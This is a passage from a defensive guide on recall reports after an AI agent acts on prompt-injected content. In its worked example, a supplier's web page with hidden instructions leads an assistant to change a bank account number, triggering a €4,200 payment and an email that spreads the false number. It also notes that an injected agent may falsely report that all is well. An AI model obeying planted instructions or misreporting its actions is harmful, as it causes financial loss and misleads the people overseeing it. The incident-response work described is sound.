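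A busy operator will be most tempted to leave out the "unknown" status. Without it, a write that the search never reached looks the same in a summary as one that somebody examined and cleared. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any unrecognised tool call as irreversible unless trusted information about the tool supports a lower class. Their reviewer also left two payment tools unrated because there was too little evidence of how they worked. For a recall, the equivalent caution is to keep each unknown item on hold, or at least away from payments and outgoing messages, until somebody has examined it.

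Unknown items also affect the headline figure. If a recall has found D derived writes and verified the reversal of V of them, and U further writes are unknown, the true share of derived writes with a verified reversal lies between

V / (D + U) and V / D.

If three of six derived writes have been verified as reversed, and it is unknown whether three other writes are derived, the verified reversal rate is between 33% and 50%. It is 33% if all the unknown writes turn out to be derived and 50% if none do. Both figures assume that the search missed no other derived writes. A report that treated the unknown writes as clean would give only the 50% figure.

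### Keeping the compromised agent out of the evidence

The agent that made the bad writes is a poor source for the report. Vanlightly argues that the errors behind an agent's mistake also impair its ability to repair the mistake, so recovery should use mechanisms that don't depend on the agent's state. He bases this on only two incidents, but prompt injection is a stronger reason not to rely on the agent, because its context may still contain the attacker's text, which could include an instruction to report that everything is fine.

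The operator should take the facts from logs and systems that the agent can't change, and run the checks through an account the agent can't use. A separate language model can turn the results into readable prose, but it shouldn't assign the statuses. The compromised agent may still provide a useful lead, such as a file that the log missed, but someone has to find that file before it goes into the report.

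The report shouldn't quote the hidden instructions. If the report goes into the company's document store, an assistant may read the instructions there and follow them. The report can instead give an identifier for the stored copy of the page, which is enough for anyone who needs to investigate.

Besides the statuses, the report needs several details that let a reader judge how far to trust it. Some have a direct precedent, and others are inferred from how tracing and repair fail.

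| What to include | Why it matters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The contaminated source | A search from the wrong source finds the wrong writes | Inferred from the conditions of Uyar's proof |
| The log's coverage and gaps | One missing link can hide many derived writes | Inferred from Zhao and colleagues' tests |
| Confidence in the tracing | Some links are on record, while others are estimates | Inferred from the error rates of tracing methods |
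| A status for each write | Different writes need different follow-up | Inferred, apart from the three statuses in Microsoft's recall report |
| Items that a restore skipped | A partial restore can look complete | Claude Code's warning and debug log |
| Sound work lost | Its owners may need to redo it | Inferred from tests in which repairs erased later work |
| People to notify | They may still be relying on the old version | Brown and Patterson, and Article 19 for personal data |
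| Decisions left to people | A program can't know why somebody acted | Brown and Patterson's treatment of users' later actions |
| Evidence from outside the agent | The agent may be mistaken or still under the attacker's influence | Vanlightly for recovery, extended here to the report |

### The report on the supplier's page

Suppose the assistant read the poisoned page on Monday 9 November, the second agent paid the invoice on the 11th, and the supplier called about the missing money on the 16th. The company's recall report, written on the 18th, might begin with these facts.

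| Item | Entry at 17:00 on 18 November |
|---|---|
| Contaminated source | The supplier's web page as the assistant read it at 09:12 on 9 November. The evidence log holds the copy |
| How the operator found it | Traced back from the payment (W8) through the supplier record (W5) |
| Log coverage | Every input, model call and write by both agents since 9 November, except for 20 minutes on 12 November when the log service was down |
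| Tracing confidence | High for the six derived writes, because the log records each link and the contents match. Moderate for clearing the room booking (W3), which rests on reruns |
| Sound work lost | A colleague's spelling correction inside the paragraph deleted from W6 |
| People notified | The supplier, both recipients of W7, and three colleagues who opened the old W4 |
| People still to notify | One colleague who edited W6 and is on leave until 23 November |
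| Decisions left to people | The finance manager decides whether to accept a partial refund. The head of security decides when the assistant may read outside web pages again |

The second part gives the status of each write.

| Write | Status | Evidence and remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| W1, meeting note | Kept after review | The assistant saved it before reading the page, and it is unchanged |
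| W2, memory note | Reversed and verified | No store returns it, and the assistant did not use the false number in repeated tests in new sessions |
| W3, room booking | Kept after review | In 20 reruns without the hidden text, the assistant booked the same room each time. The organiser still needs it |
| W4, weekly summary | Reversed and verified | The system rebuilt it from clean notes. A person checked the four true facts and found no mention of a new account |
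| W5, supplier record | Reversed and verified | The old account number is back, the supplier confirmed it by phone, and the newer phone number is intact |
| W6, shared document | Reversed but unverified | The online copy is correct. Two laptops with offline copies have not connected since the repair |
| W7, email | Irreversible, correction sent | The operator phoned both recipients on 16 November. One had saved the number and agreed to delete it. Both said they had made no payment to it |
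| W8, payment | Pending | The bank has the claim for €4,200 and expects to reply by 30 November. The accounts team has paid the supplier separately, using the verified account |
| Three other supplier records | Unknown | The database shows that the assistant changed them during the gap in the log. Payments to those suppliers are on hold until someone checks the account numbers |

The correction appears beside W7's status because the correction reduced the danger but did not retrieve the information. The company also has only the recipients' word that nobody used the number. The status could arguably be "compensated" if both recipients confirmed in writing that they had deleted the number, but a reader who saw only that label might assume no copy was left.

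W5 has the opposite problem. Its status describes the supplier record as it is now, so a reader could easily miss the damage the false number caused while it was in the record. The entry for W8 covers that damage. A report that listed only repaired records would omit the missing €4,200.

The last row is the most urgent. The three supplier records may be fine, but if one contains an attacker's account number, the next payment run could lose more money than W8 did. The finance team can find out in about an hour by comparing the account numbers with signed contracts, which don't depend on the assistant's log.

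The operator should issue a new version of the report whenever a status changes, and keep the old ones, because people may have acted on them. If the money comes back, W8's status changes to compensated, and the report lists any shortfall as a loss. If the bank refuses, the status changes to failed, and the finance manager has to decide which route to try next.
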